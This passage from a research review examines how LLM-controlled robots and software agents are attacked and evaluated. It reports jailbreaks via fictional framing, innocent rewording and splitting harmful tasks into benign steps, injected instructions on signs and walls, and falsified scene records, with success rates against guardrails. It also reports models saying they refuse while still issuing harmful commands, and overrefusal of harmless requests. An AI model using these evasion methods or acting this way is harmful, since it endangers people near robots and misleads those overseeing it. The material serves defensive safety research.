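| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 41.2% | 52.0% |
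| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion parameters | 53.2% | 31.5% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 0% | 41.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro almost always produced a working plan, but more than a quarter of its plans were dangerous. Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in feasibility but only 4.5 points in safety intention. So larger models safely complete more tasks mainly because more of their plans work.

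The better planners also wrote more plans that worked but were dangerous. Subtracting the share of safe plans from the share of working ones gives 0.5% of tasks for the smallest Llama, 31% for the largest, and 43% for DeepSeek with reasoning. A planner that gets better at planning without getting better at avoiding danger becomes more dangerous, at least until nearly all of its plans work.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues summarise their results as S ≈ F × SI, where SI is safety intention, and the formula fits the 23 models very closely (R² = 0.99). But by definition, S equals F times the share of working plans that are safe, so the formula adds only that this share is about the same as SI. The two are close for the best planners but much less so for models in the middle of the table. Qwen3-Coder's working plans, for example, were safe 31.5% of the time, while its SI was 47.2%. One possible reason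 is that the program skips actions that don't exist, so a garbled plan has fewer chances to trigger a danger, which would inflate SI.

In another experiment, which involved no attacker, the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the list of things the robot could do in 50 tasks. GPT-5-mini still produced working plans almost every time, but its safety score fell by 22.9 points. An attacker who could clutter a planner's input might cause the same effect deliberately.

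The models would do better on a random sample of the benchmark, because the hard tasks are the ones that a panel of seven models had already found difficult. The researchers ran the proprietary models in November 2025, and newer ones have since come out. The results still contrast sharply with those on CAPSafe, the Toshiba benchmark, where Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the dangerous actions when asked about them directly. DESPITE doesn't include such questions, and its tasks are different, but the gap suggests that models often fail to use knowledge they have.

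Two older datasets measure how often agents refuse openly hazardous requests. SafeAgentBench (2024) has 750 household tasks. Zhang, Qu and colleagues report that the best system tested on it rejected only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks. AgentSafe has 1,350 tasks and scores refusals, plans and step-by-step execution in a simulator. Both rely partly on a language model as judge.

### The attacks of 2024

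Three attack studies from 2024 shaped later work. Their success rates are out of date because the target models are obsolete, but researchers can still test each new planner for the weaknesses these studies found.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decision-Level Through Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Embodied Models*, asked whether text added to an ordinary request can divert a planner to a different task. Their dataset, EIRAD, uses 100 scenes from a household simulator. The attacker wants the plan to fail in any way in 500 cases and wants a particular result in another 500. Only 50 of those particular results are harmful, such as breaking a mirror. The attack is white-box, meaning that a program uses the model's weights to compute the added text, which need not make sense to a human reader. The planner is vulnerable because it cannot mark part of its input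 as irrelevant, so every word can influence the steps it plans.

The researchers attacked Otter and TaPA, two open models tuned on instructions and tasks, and Llama-2-7b-chat, a general chatbot. They counted a targeted attack as successful if at least one step of the plan closely resembled the attacker's goal. Attacks with harmful goals succeeded 22% of the time on TaPA, 86% on Otter and 92% on Llama. When the researchers only wanted the plan to go wrong, the order reversed, and they succeeded 100% of the time on TaPA, 80% on Otter and 57% on Llama. TaPA's plans were very easy to disrupt but hard to direct towards harm, a difference that a single robustness score would not show.

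As an early form of execution rate, EIRAD also had people judge whether the robot could carry out the plans from successful attacks in the given scene. For the harmful goals, they judged 72% of TaPA's plans feasible, 84% of Otter's and 78% of Llama's. Multiplying these figures by the attack success rates shows that 16% of all attempts on TaPA, and about 72% on each of the other two, produced a plan judged feasible. No robot carried out the plans, so these figures only measure how often a plan looked feasible.

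The success measure is also generous. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is to open the toaster and place "it" on the table. The planner's steps are to open the toaster, put the toast on the table and close the toaster, and the paper presents this as a close match.

The attacker in *BadRobot* by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) knows nothing about the model and can only talk to the robot as an ordinary user would. The researchers found that jailbreaks made for chatbots mostly failed on robots. The jailbreaks conflicted with the planner's standing instructions to act as a robotic assistant, and most existing harmful questions asked for text, so even a successful attack led to no physical action. The researchers therefore wrote 277 requests for harmful physical actions and tested three ways of getting a planner to accept them. All the planning systems they highlight were vulnerable, including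 Code as Policies and ProgPrompt. They also attacked a physical robot arm.

The first method, the contextual jailbreak, places the harmful request in a fictional scenario. It exploits the conflict between the model's safety training and its readiness to play a role. A model that takes on the role tends to produce both harmful words and harmful actions.

The second weakness depends on how planners format their answers. Many produce a reply for the user and, in a separate field, commands for the robot. When asked to attack someone with a knife, GPT-3.5-turbo apologised in the reply but put the movement in the command field. A person listening to the robot would think it had declined. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call this safety misalignment and attribute it to training that teaches a model to refuse far more thoroughly in conversation than in code-like output. This looks like the easiest of the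 three weaknesses to fix outside the model, since ordinary software can discard any command that arrives with a refusal.

The third method, conceptual deception, describes the harmful act in innocent words. A planner may refuse to poison a person but accept a literal description of the movement that would do it. According to the paper, this happens because the model does not work out what the movement leads to. This is harder to fix because the instruction lacks the words a filter would look for, and the harm can be recognized only from the scene. Some versions spread the act over several instructions, which makes them attacks by decomposition.

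Under BadRobot's formal definition, an attack succeeds if the planner issues an unsafe command, whether or not the robot could carry it out. POEX, a third study from 2024, by Lu and colleagues, examines what happens after the command is issued. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents in the physical world, POEX found that many jailbreaks yield plans that look harmful but produce no harmful action. Some of these plans call commands that the robot doesn't have, some contain logical errors, and some require the arm to move in ways its joints do not allow.

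POEX's own attack therefore includes a group of models that evaluate whether a plan can be executed. An attacker who can detect invented commands and muddled logic in a plan can try again until they disappear, but no wording can change the limits of the arm's joints. A defender who finds that most jailbreaks fail because of invented commands or muddled logic shouldn't expect that protection to last.

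### RoboJailBench

Each of these studies used its own requests and its own definition of success. Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJailBench*, put several attacks through one test, with newer planners. They began with the consequences that an attack on a robot might have, which they took from industrial safety standards, Asimov's laws and reports of real accidents. The result is a list of 18:

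- collision with people, with other robots or with objects
- excessive force, unsafe motion, and entrapment or crushing
- recording without permission, and misuse, sharing or retention of data
- discrimination, deception, hateful conduct and pornography
- public disruption, theft, trespassing, and terrorism or weaponisation

Each scene in the benchmark has one harmful request and one harmless one. In one scene, the robot should agree to put a water bottle in a drawer but refuse to smash it against the counter. The harmless requests reveal models that score well on safety by refusing everything. The team wrote requests for 90 new scenes, five for each consequence, and had a model write requests for 500 images from five existing datasets, four of robots and one of self-driving cars.

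They then told five models to answer "deny" to malicious requests and "okay" to benign ones. The first row of the table shows results for Google's robot planner, and the other rows show results for general-purpose models.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview | 88.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 93.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 96.0% | 95.9% |
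| GPT-5.4 Nano | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.3% | 94.9% |

The model made for robots refused harmful instructions least often on average, with rates ranging from 65% on a set of close-contact manipulation scenes to 99% on the driving images. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused most often, but it also refused almost a fifth of the harmless requests on the 90 new scenes.

These scores are high partly because the test is easy. The models had explicit instructions to look for malice, and the prompt that generated most of the harmful requests required them to be unmistakably malicious. A planner in a kitchen usually has no such instructions, and the dangers in DESPITE are the kind nobody mentions.

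Yeke and colleagues tested the attacks only on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. They used the three BadRobot methods and RoboPAIR, an automated attack from *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024). The table pools the results over all 590 harmful requests, which were tested with no added defence.

| Form of the request | Accepted overall | Lowest and highest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 12% | 1% to 35% |
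| Safety misalignment | 9% | 1% to 30% |
| Contextual jailbreak | 22% | 1% to 47% |
| RoboPAIR | 56% | 17% to 81% |
| Conceptual deception | 75% | 29% to 99% |

The attack did no better than simply asking, but the test can't show whether planners have outgrown the safety misalignment weakness, in which a model refuses in one field of its output and gives a movement command in another. The test allowed only "okay" or "deny" as an answer, so there was no second field for a command.

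Fictional framing seems to have lost much of its effect on this model. Innocent wording has not, but its 75% success rate may include requests that were no longer harmful. The benchmark counts an attack as successful whenever the model accepts the reworded request, and no one checked whether carrying it out would still cause the original harm. The model was right to accept if the rewording removed the danger along with the alarming words, and failed only if the request still described the same act.

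The two defences in the benchmark each helped against a different attack. A prompt from Google, which reminds the model that the situation is real, cut the contextual jailbreak's success rate from 22% to 9%. RoboGuard, a guardrail that checks plans against safety rules, cut RoboPAIR's from 56% to 36%. Neither helped much against conceptual deception, which still succeeded 72% of the time against the prompt and 75% against RoboGuard. RoboGuard first has a model translate the request into a plan, and Yeke and colleagues noticed that this step sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently".

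### Whether newer planners refuse more

Much of the apparent improvement from SafeAgentBench's 10% refusal rate in 2024 to RoboJailBench's 88% to 98% may come from how the two benchmarks test refusal. In RoboJailBench the model only has to classify a request as "okay" or "deny", while in SafeAgentBench it has to stop carrying out a task it has been given.

The two models in the Robocurve test of September 2026 are newer than any in either benchmark, and they explicitly refused in only about 7% of the hazardous trials. A recent, capable model can therefore still refuse very little when operating a robot. The tasks differed from those in the benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that refusals have become rarer.

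DESPITE doesn't show steady progress between model versions either. Gemini 3 Pro had a slightly lower safety intention than Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 without reasoning scored 54.5%, far below GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort, although the two settings are too different for a fair comparison of the models. Reasoning alone doesn't ensure a high score, since the open models that reason stayed below 57%. Zhang, Qu and colleagues suspect that a few companies' training methods explain the higher scores, but those companies publish too little about their methods to show which part matters. Google has since replaced Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 with ER 2, and RoboJailBench's scores for the older planner don't show how the new one would perform.

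### From compliance to danger

A robot may fail to cause harm even when its planner complies with a harmful instruction, partly because some plans would not work. EIRAD's reviewers rejected between 16% and 28% of the harmful plans as unworkable just by looking at them, and POEX found that failures of this kind were common. RoboJailBench has no plans to inspect, and its 75% is a bypass rate against a single model. The hazard success rate on a real robot could be a small fraction of that.

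A robot can still be unsafe when its planner refuses harmful instructions. GPT-3.5-turbo refused in words but issued the command anyway. Planners can also create danger when the instructions are harmless, as they were in DESPITE, where the best model still produced a dangerous plan on almost a fifth of the hard tasks. This second problem may well be the larger one for a household robot, because honest requests vastly outnumber attacks.

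Compliance is still worth measuring because it affects how many harmful actions the other protections have to stop. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes ROSClaw, a system by Cardenas and colleagues that checks each action against a set of safety limits before a robot performs it. Some of the language models they connected to it proposed forbidden actions up to 4.8 times as often as others. If the check misses the same small share of forbidden actions from every model, the robot with the worst model will perform almost five times as many of them as the robot with the best.

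## Experiments with harmful instructions divided into steps

When a planner refuses a harmful request, the attacker can leave out the goal and ask only for the steps that lead to it. The most complete test of this method on robots used Blindfold, an automated attack that Huang and colleagues in Hong Kong and Cambridge published in March 2026. In a simulated home with GPT-4o as the planner, about 7% of harmful instructions led to the intended harm when given plainly, compared with about 72% when Blindfold was used.

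### Why a planner may accept the steps

In an example from Huang and colleagues' conference slides, an attacker wants a robot to heat someone's phone. A planner can refuse the direct request based on its wording alone. When the request is divided into steps, it mentions only ordinary movements, such as picking up the phone and going to the microwave. To refuse these steps, the planner has to work out where the phone will end up and what could happen to it there. Huang and colleagues argue that planners are poor at predicting such physical consequences.

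Newer models seem to have the knowledge but often fail to use it. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave robots whole instructions, including one to put a can of compressed air on a burner. Models complied in 174 runs on a physical robot and never noted that the can might burst or catch fire. They do point out these dangers when asked about the same task in writing. Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals across all the robot trials came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the sign of danger was already visible in the first image. Sun and colleagues infer that models check for harm once at the start and rarely again. If that is right, dividing a request helps an attacker because nothing looks wrong at the start, when the planner checks.

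### Blindfold in a simulated home

Blindfold assumes an attacker in a public place, such as a shopping mall, who can speak or type to the robot but doesn't know which model runs it. Repeated attempts would attract attention, so the attacker gets only one. The attacker can look at the room beforehand, and the main objects are assumed to stay where they were. A language model on the attacker's computer uses a description of the room to plan the steps. A rule-based program then checks that they are feasible, for example that the robot's hand is empty before it picks something up. Another component makes the purpose of the sequence harder for a safety check to recognise.

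Huang and colleagues took malicious instructions from BadRobot and SafeAgentBench and removed those that the VirtualHome simulator could not handle, leaving 187. They built the robot's planner on ProgPrompt and added a safeguard from POEX that prompts the model to check both the instruction and its own output. They averaged the results over ten runs.

Blindfold got past the safeguard in more than 80% of attempts on each of the eight models tested. Four were open models (Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Phi-4) and four were commercial (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The BadRobot and POEX attacks stayed below 55% on the open models and below 40% on the commercial ones. The comparison favours Blindfold because POEX normally relies on access to the model's weights and many rounds of trial and error. Under the single-attempt rule, the researchers had to use a version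 prepared on a different model.

The bypass rate also stayed above 85% with three other planning frameworks, including Code as Policies, and above 90% in three other simulators. In ManiSkill, a simulator with more complex robot control, the planner more often accepted the steps and then failed to carry them out. Across 100 repetitions of the attack for each of 20 instructions, the bypass rate was above 90%, so the high rates don't depend on a few lucky runs.

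### Getting past the check and getting the job done

Huang and colleagues removed the parts of Blindfold one at a time to find out what each contributes. The table gives their results for GPT-4o. The last column, the hazard success rate, is the product of the other two.

| What the attacker sends | Bypass rate | Execution rate | Share of all attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful instruction as it stands | 27.4% | 26.4% | 7% |
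| Steps checked for feasibility but not disguised | 59.8% | 80.1% | 48% |
| Steps disguised but not checked for feasibility | 88.4% | 41.9% | 37% |
| Steps both checked and disguised | 93.2% | 77.6% | 72% |

Replacing the plain instruction with checked steps raised overall success from 7% to 48%. The bypass rate roughly doubled and the execution rate tripled, so the larger gain came from doing the robot's planning for it. GPT-4o often wrote faulty plans when it had only the goal, and Blindfold supplied a plan that had already passed a feasibility check. This would help less against a better planner. On DESPITE's hardest tasks, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort produced working plans 99.5% of the time without help.

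The rise from 7% to 48% can't be attributed to dividing the instructions alone, because the attacker's version also includes knowledge of the room, the feasibility check and some rewording. The two execution rates also cover different instructions. About 51 of the 187 plain instructions got through, compared with about 112 of the divided ones, and those 51 may have been unusually vague or hard to carry out.

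An earlier test came closer to isolating the effect of division. The researchers wrote the steps by hand for 100 instructions and gave them to Llama 3.1 with no added safeguard. The bypass rate rose sharply from under 55%. The execution rate also rose but stayed much lower, partly because some of the handwritten steps didn't suit the robot or the room. Division alone can therefore bypass a model's built-in refusals, but an attacker also needs a feasible plan to cause physical harm.

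The other comparisons in the table are cleaner. Adding the disguise to checked steps raised the bypass rate by 33 points and lowered the execution rate by 2.5 points, increasing overall success from 48% to 72%. Adding the feasibility check to disguised steps raised the execution rate from 42% to 78% and overall success from 37% to 72%. The bypass rate rose only from 88% to 93%, so that measure alone could make the check seem unimportant.

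Without the disguise, the safeguard stopped about 40% of the step sequences. Blindfold puts all its steps in one message, so the safeguard could consider them together, whereas the filter in the step-filter argument judges each step alone. The experiment therefore shows that a prompted language model often fails to recognise a harmful plan even when it receives every step at once. It doesn't measure how much worse a filter would do if it received the steps separately.

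The results for Phi-4 follow the same order, with overall success of about 4% for plain instructions, 30% for undisguised steps and 46% for the full attack. Huang and colleagues write that Blindfold's execution rates ranged from 60.3% to 74.5% across all the models, but their table lists 46.9% for Phi-4 and 77.6% for GPT-4o. If the stated range is right, overall success would be at most 69% instead of 72% on GPT-4o, and at least 59% instead of 46% on Phi-4. The GPT-4o result is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. The gap matters because Huang and colleagues argue that stronger models become more dangerous once an attacker gets past their refusals.

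### The trial on a robot arm

The researchers then tried 20 instructions on a real xArm 6, a robot arm with six joints, with GPT-4o as the planner. Five instructions called for harm with a tool, five for direct physical harm, five for damage to objects and five for a breach of privacy. The team kept the prompt-based safeguard and switched on the arm's safe mode, which limits its speed, acceleration and joint angles.

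Eighteen of the 20 instructions got through (a bypass rate of 90%), and the arm carried out 12 of those 18 (an execution rate of 67%). The overall success rate was 60%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 39% to 78%.

A toy stood in for the person and water for the toxic liquid, so no one was at risk. The text given to the planner still described a person and a toxic liquid, so the trial shows that GPT-4o would direct an arm to hurt what the text described as a person. In one run, the arm closed its gripper on the toy's hair. Safe mode did not prevent this because it limits how the arm moves, regardless of what the arm is touching.

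The team also supplied the objects' coordinates so that vision errors would not dominate the results. A robot that had to locate everything with its own cameras would probably complete fewer attacks. But poor vision can also make a planner more likely to comply with harmful instructions. In the robot trials by Sun and colleagues, models most often failed to refuse because they misidentified the object and missed the hazard. The true descriptions in the Blindfold trial therefore made the attacks easier to carry out, but should also have made them easier to refuse.

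Not all of the 12 successes represent serious injuries. The instructions included pinching someone's skin and tearing up a document. For some of the privacy tasks, such as eavesdropping on a conversation, it isn't obvious what a robot arm would have to do to succeed.

### Defences borrowed from chatbots

Huang and colleagues tested three existing defences in the simulator, again with GPT-4o. Blindfold's bypass rate had been 93.2% before they were applied.

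| Defence | How it works | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Changes the probabilities of the model's next words to favour safer output | 88.7% |
| Llama Guard | Uses a separate model to screen inputs and outputs | 86.1% |
| VeriSafe | Checks the output against formal safety rules | 76.5% |

VeriSafe helped most, probably because its rules apply to what the robot is about to do, not just the request's wording. Huang and colleagues recommend developing this approach into guardrails that follow the whole sequence of actions and use camera images. They did not test a guardrail that inspects the room just before a dangerous step, such as one that looks for metal before the robot starts a microwave.

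They reported only bypass rates for these defences, so it is unclear how many of the remaining attacks would have ended in harm, or how many harmless requests VeriSafe would have blocked to achieve its 17-point reduction.

### Whether newer robots need the steps at all

All eight of Blindfold's target models date from 2024 or early 2025, and no independent replication of the attack is known. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Blindfold but tests five other attacks. The one most similar to Blindfold, BadRobot's innocent rewording, led to the harmful result in 32% of attempts on an unguarded GPT-4o planner. The other four succeeded in 48% to 55% of attempts.

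Tests of late-2026 models suggest that an attacker may not need to divide a harmful request into steps. The seven models that Sun and colleagues tested refused 73% of harmful requests in text but only 19% when they controlled a simulated arm through camera images and gripper commands. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave 36 tasks to coding agents that were built on GPT-6-generation models and wrote their own programs to control an arm. The tasks included malicious requests, harmless requests in dangerous scenes, and injected instructions. The agents refused none of the tasks and reached an unsafe state in 72% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

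If a robot accepts the whole request and can plan well by itself, the attacker gains little by writing out the steps. Dividing the request would still matter if a separate guardrail checks the instructions or the developer has trained the planner to refuse more reliably.

The agent itself can also divide a harmful instruction into harmless-looking steps. In the physical trials by Sun and Zhang, a user asked outright for prohibited images, and the agent broke each drawing into strokes on a whiteboard. A guardrail that checked one movement at a time would detect nothing offensive in a single stroke.

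### Divided tasks on software agents

The best evidence on how newer models handle divided requests comes from agents that operate software. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, was first released in June 2026 and later extended to newer models. It presents DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks involving databases, code repositories, file storage and messaging, with goals such as falsifying audit records or changing salaries. The researchers built each task from a chain of dependent operations so that it would divide naturally, then used GPT-4o to split it into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

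The agent received each subtask in a fresh conversation, as if the attacker were using several accounts, so it had no memory of earlier subtasks, but its changes to files and records remained. Kothamasu and colleagues counted a task as complete only if it passed every check, most of which inspected the final state of the software. Their "attack success rate" is therefore close to a hazard success rate, while Blindfold uses the same term for its bypass rate.

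| Model | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Completed, whole | Completed, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

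Dividing tasks into steps cut refusal rates from around 90% to between 6% and 17% for most models, even though a divided task counted as refused if the agent declined a single subtask. The two newest commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused more divided tasks than the others and completed fewer than the smaller models from the same companies. Refusals explain only part of the difference in completion, since Claude Opus 5's completion rate was 25 percentage points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's but its refusal rate was only 8 points higher. After reading the agents' records, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the failures to overthinking. They classed every failure without an explicit refusal as a lack of capability, which could include cases where a model held back without saying so.

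The results for Qwen3-Coder suggest that dividing a task makes it easier as well as less suspicious. The model rarely refused even the whole tasks, but it often failed to finish them. It completed 21% of the whole tasks it accepted and 33% of the divided ones. A small Llama model with its refusals removed accepted every whole task and completed none. As with Blindfold on GPT-4o, the attacker benefits from doing some of the agent's planning.

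Kothamasu and colleagues also tested a premise of the step-filter argument, that each step of a harmful task can look legitimate alone. They showed three guard models all 1,522 subtasks one at a time, and each model labelled about 97% of them benign. If flags were independent across steps, a filter that flagged the other 3% would still flag at least one step in about 17% of six-step tasks, but an attacker with several accounts could try again after being flagged.

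The low refusal rates are probably relevant to robots, because general-purpose models of this kind can also serve as robot planners. The completion rates are much less relevant, because a software agent can usually resend a rejected database command, but a robot that drops a glass cannot try again with the same glass. DecompBench also combines division with disguise, as Blindfold does, and has no version that tests the two separately.

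Clearing the conversation also hides more from a software agent than from a robot, whose camera may still show what earlier steps left in the room. It is unclear how often planners would notice such evidence, though the burner trials suggest they may often miss it.

### Requests spread over several messages

An attacker can also spread the steps over one conversation, where the agent remembers what it has already done. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) converted 365 harmful software tasks into conversations averaging about three user messages. The share of tasks completed rose by an average of 16 percentage points across six models. The increase ranged from about 9 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 27 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer conversations raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate further on a set of 70 tasks.

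However, only 30% of those conversations divide the task into parts. The other 70% keep the harmful task whole and reach it indirectly, so the 16-point rise does not measure the effect of division alone.

Kothamasu and colleagues ran three agents on the same benchmark and found that dividing the tasks into steps reduced refusals less than it did on their own benchmark, DecompBench. For GPT-5 mini, refusals fell from 46% to 24%, compared with 88% to 6% on DecompBench. The researchers attribute the difference to DecompBench's tasks, which are more plainly harmful when whole and look more innocent when divided. Memory of earlier messages may also have helped the agents recognise what was happening, but the two benchmarks' tasks differ too much to tell.

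Both benchmarks fix the sequence of requests in advance. *Helpful to a Fault* tests an attacker who begins with a step-by-step plan and a harmless persona, then adapts each message to the agent's last reply. It reports that tool-using agents completed substantially more illicit tasks under this attack than when given single requests. Blindfold's attacker cannot adapt this way because the robot receives the whole sequence at once. A person standing beside a robot could choose each request after watching how it carried out the last one, but someone else might notice.

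*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes a defense for software agents. Before each new action, the method combines evidence from the whole conversation. It steers the model to stop once the harmful purpose becomes apparent, even if the latest message looks harmless.

Huang and colleagues suggest that Blindfold's steps could be sent over several messages, but they did not test this. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) uses four-turn conversations with robot planners, but its attacker injects false safety warnings rather than dividing a harmful request. No known test has spread a harmful request over several messages to a robot, so it is unclear whether the traces that earlier steps leave in a room make such an attack easier to stop.

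## Experiments with misleading text, state reports and messages

An attacker who cannot give a robot orders can still influence it through text it reads while working for someone else, such as a sign, the software's record of the room, or a message from another robot. The user's request is harmless and the planner reads every word correctly, but the words influence the planner in ways they should not.

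### What a text means and what it may change

Suppose a kitchen robot is clearing a table when it sees a note telling it to throw the plates away. The note's meaning is clear, but whether the robot should obey depends on who wrote it and what that person has the authority to decide. The robot could ask the user about the note, but it shouldn't let the note replace its task.

Other sources have authority over different things. The perception software may report where the plates are, and another robot may report that it has swept the floor, but neither should set a new goal. A language-model planner often receives all these inputs as text in one prompt, where nothing enforces these limits. In their Wuhan survey, Liu and colleagues therefore record the source and authority of information separately from its form.

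The distinction affects which remedies can work. A rule against taking orders from signs would keep the robot from obeying the note about the plates, but it would not protect against a false report that the oven is off, because the perception software is supposed to report such facts. A person or a system has to check whether the report is true.

### Signs in the scene

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether signs could redirect drones and cars controlled by models that process images and text. The attacker can't touch the vehicle or its software, but knows its task and standing instructions and can test signs on the same model beforehand. A program searches for wording and colours that work from many viewpoints, since the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see.

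The researchers used three tasks. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a car had to decide what to do at a junction, and another drone had to find a particular police car. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer on images that the program had not used in its search.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
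|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL2.5, a small open model, gave the attacker's answer on a third of the driving images even without a sign, so adding the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made almost no such errors without a sign but followed the signs more often, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better text recognition. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, but the result is consistent with the expectation that models that read text better are easier to attack this way.

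The researchers also printed signs for a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked by a second vehicle. Without a sign, GPT-4o chose to drive forward 4% of the time. With a sign on the blocking vehicle it did so 88% of the time, and with a sign at the side, 93%. The corresponding figures for InternVL2.5 were 17%, 54% and 42%. These percentages measure decisions based on photographs taken under different lighting and from different positions, not collisions. Tests with a simulated drone better measure the physical result. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when a sign there labelled it safe.

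GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it often noticed the danger. In one case it read the sign, noted that driving forward could cause a collision, and drove forward anyway because the sign suggested this was safe. Its written explanation may not match how it reached the decision, but it had clearly received the information it needed to stop.

The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance, though appearance also had a large effect. On the landing task, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 72.8% when the program also chose the colours. Legibility may explain part of the difference. Testing only plain black-and-white signs would have greatly underestimated the attack's success rate.

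Some signs mislead without giving an order. In the police car task, the attacker put a false label on a civilian car, and the drone accepted it as evidence. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes a related attack in which a sticker with an object's name makes a household robot fetch the wrong thing. The sticker overrides the robot's object detector, so the robot's error is closer to misperceiving an object than to trusting text too much.

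### Instructions on a wall

Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, tested a more extreme case in which the robot's only request comes from text on a wall, not from a user. The attacker cannot speak to the robot, send it messages or see inside its model. An automated system writes short texts and suggests where to put them.

This attack did better than eleven existing methods across six models and 3,957 simulated combinations of task and scene. It succeeded 75% of the time on Qwen3-VL and 59% on GPT-4o. BadRobot's innocent rewording, the most recent of the direct attacks on robots in the comparison, succeeded 30% of the time.

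Text on a wall can also make a robot refuse a harmless request, for example by making an ordinary job look dangerous. Li and colleagues report that such text lowered the rate of successful planning by 77% for Qwen3-VL and 57% for GPT-4o. In their tests of two existing defences, the attack that induces harm still succeeded 52% of the time against Qwen3Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, and 65% of the time against SAP.

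Burbano and colleagues discuss two simple ways to limit what signs can make a robot do, though they tested neither. The robot could accept instructions only from authenticated people. That might suit a home, but on a public street the robot also needs to obey people it can't authenticate, such as a road worker with a stop sign. It could instead ignore all text, but then it would ignore the road worker's sign too. The researchers conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate given its surroundings and mission.

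One possible compromise is to let a stranger's sign make a robot more cautious but never less cautious. The drone would have to inspect the roof itself whatever the sign claimed, and the car would still stop for the road worker. But anyone could stop the robot by printing a sign, which is the refusal problem that Li and colleagues measured.

### Following one false fact

Many planners never receive a camera image. Other software describes the scene to them in text, and the planner treats the description as fact. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, studied what happens when an attacker can change part of this description. They write the state at step t as

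Sₜ = ⟨Oₜ, Rₜ, Qₜ, Fₜ⟩

where O lists the objects and their properties, R the relations between them, Q what the robot can do with them and which stage the task has reached, and F the feedback from earlier actions. The planner π combines this state with the user's request U to produce a plan:

Aₜ = π(U, Sₜ)

The attacker changes a few records in S and leaves the request, the planner and the room itself alone.

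Suppose a user asks for hot soup while a metal spoon is in the bowl. The attacker changes one relation in the description so that it places the spoon in a drawer. The planner writes a plan to put the bowl in the microwave and press start, which would be correct if the description were true. The arm carries out both actions successfully because the bowl's recorded position is accurate. The feedback correctly reports that the bowl is in the microwave and the microwave is on. Nothing contradicts the false record of the spoon, so the planner treats the task as finished while the microwave runs with the spoon inside.

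This attack needs no command because a planner is supposed to base its actions on the facts it receives. Anyone who controls one of those facts can influence every action that depends on it, and a filter that looks for malicious instructions will find none. If a new observation showed the spoon in the bowl, the planner might correct itself in time. An attacker might then need to falsify the feedback too, which the threat model allows.

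### How often false facts reach the final state

Liu and colleagues tested such attacks on three planners from 2026 in three simulated settings. In their examples, the robot handles the wrong object, such as a tomato when the user asked for bread. An attack counted as successful only if it produced the result the researchers had chosen in advance. Each cell below gives the share of plans that adopted the attacker's goal, then the share of runs in which the robot achieved it.

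| Planner | ProgPrompt | VoxPoser | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% / 47% | 97% / 42% | 100% / 48% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 98% / 64% | 91% / 41% | 48% / 34% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 91% / 44% | 100% / 48% | 100% / 50% |

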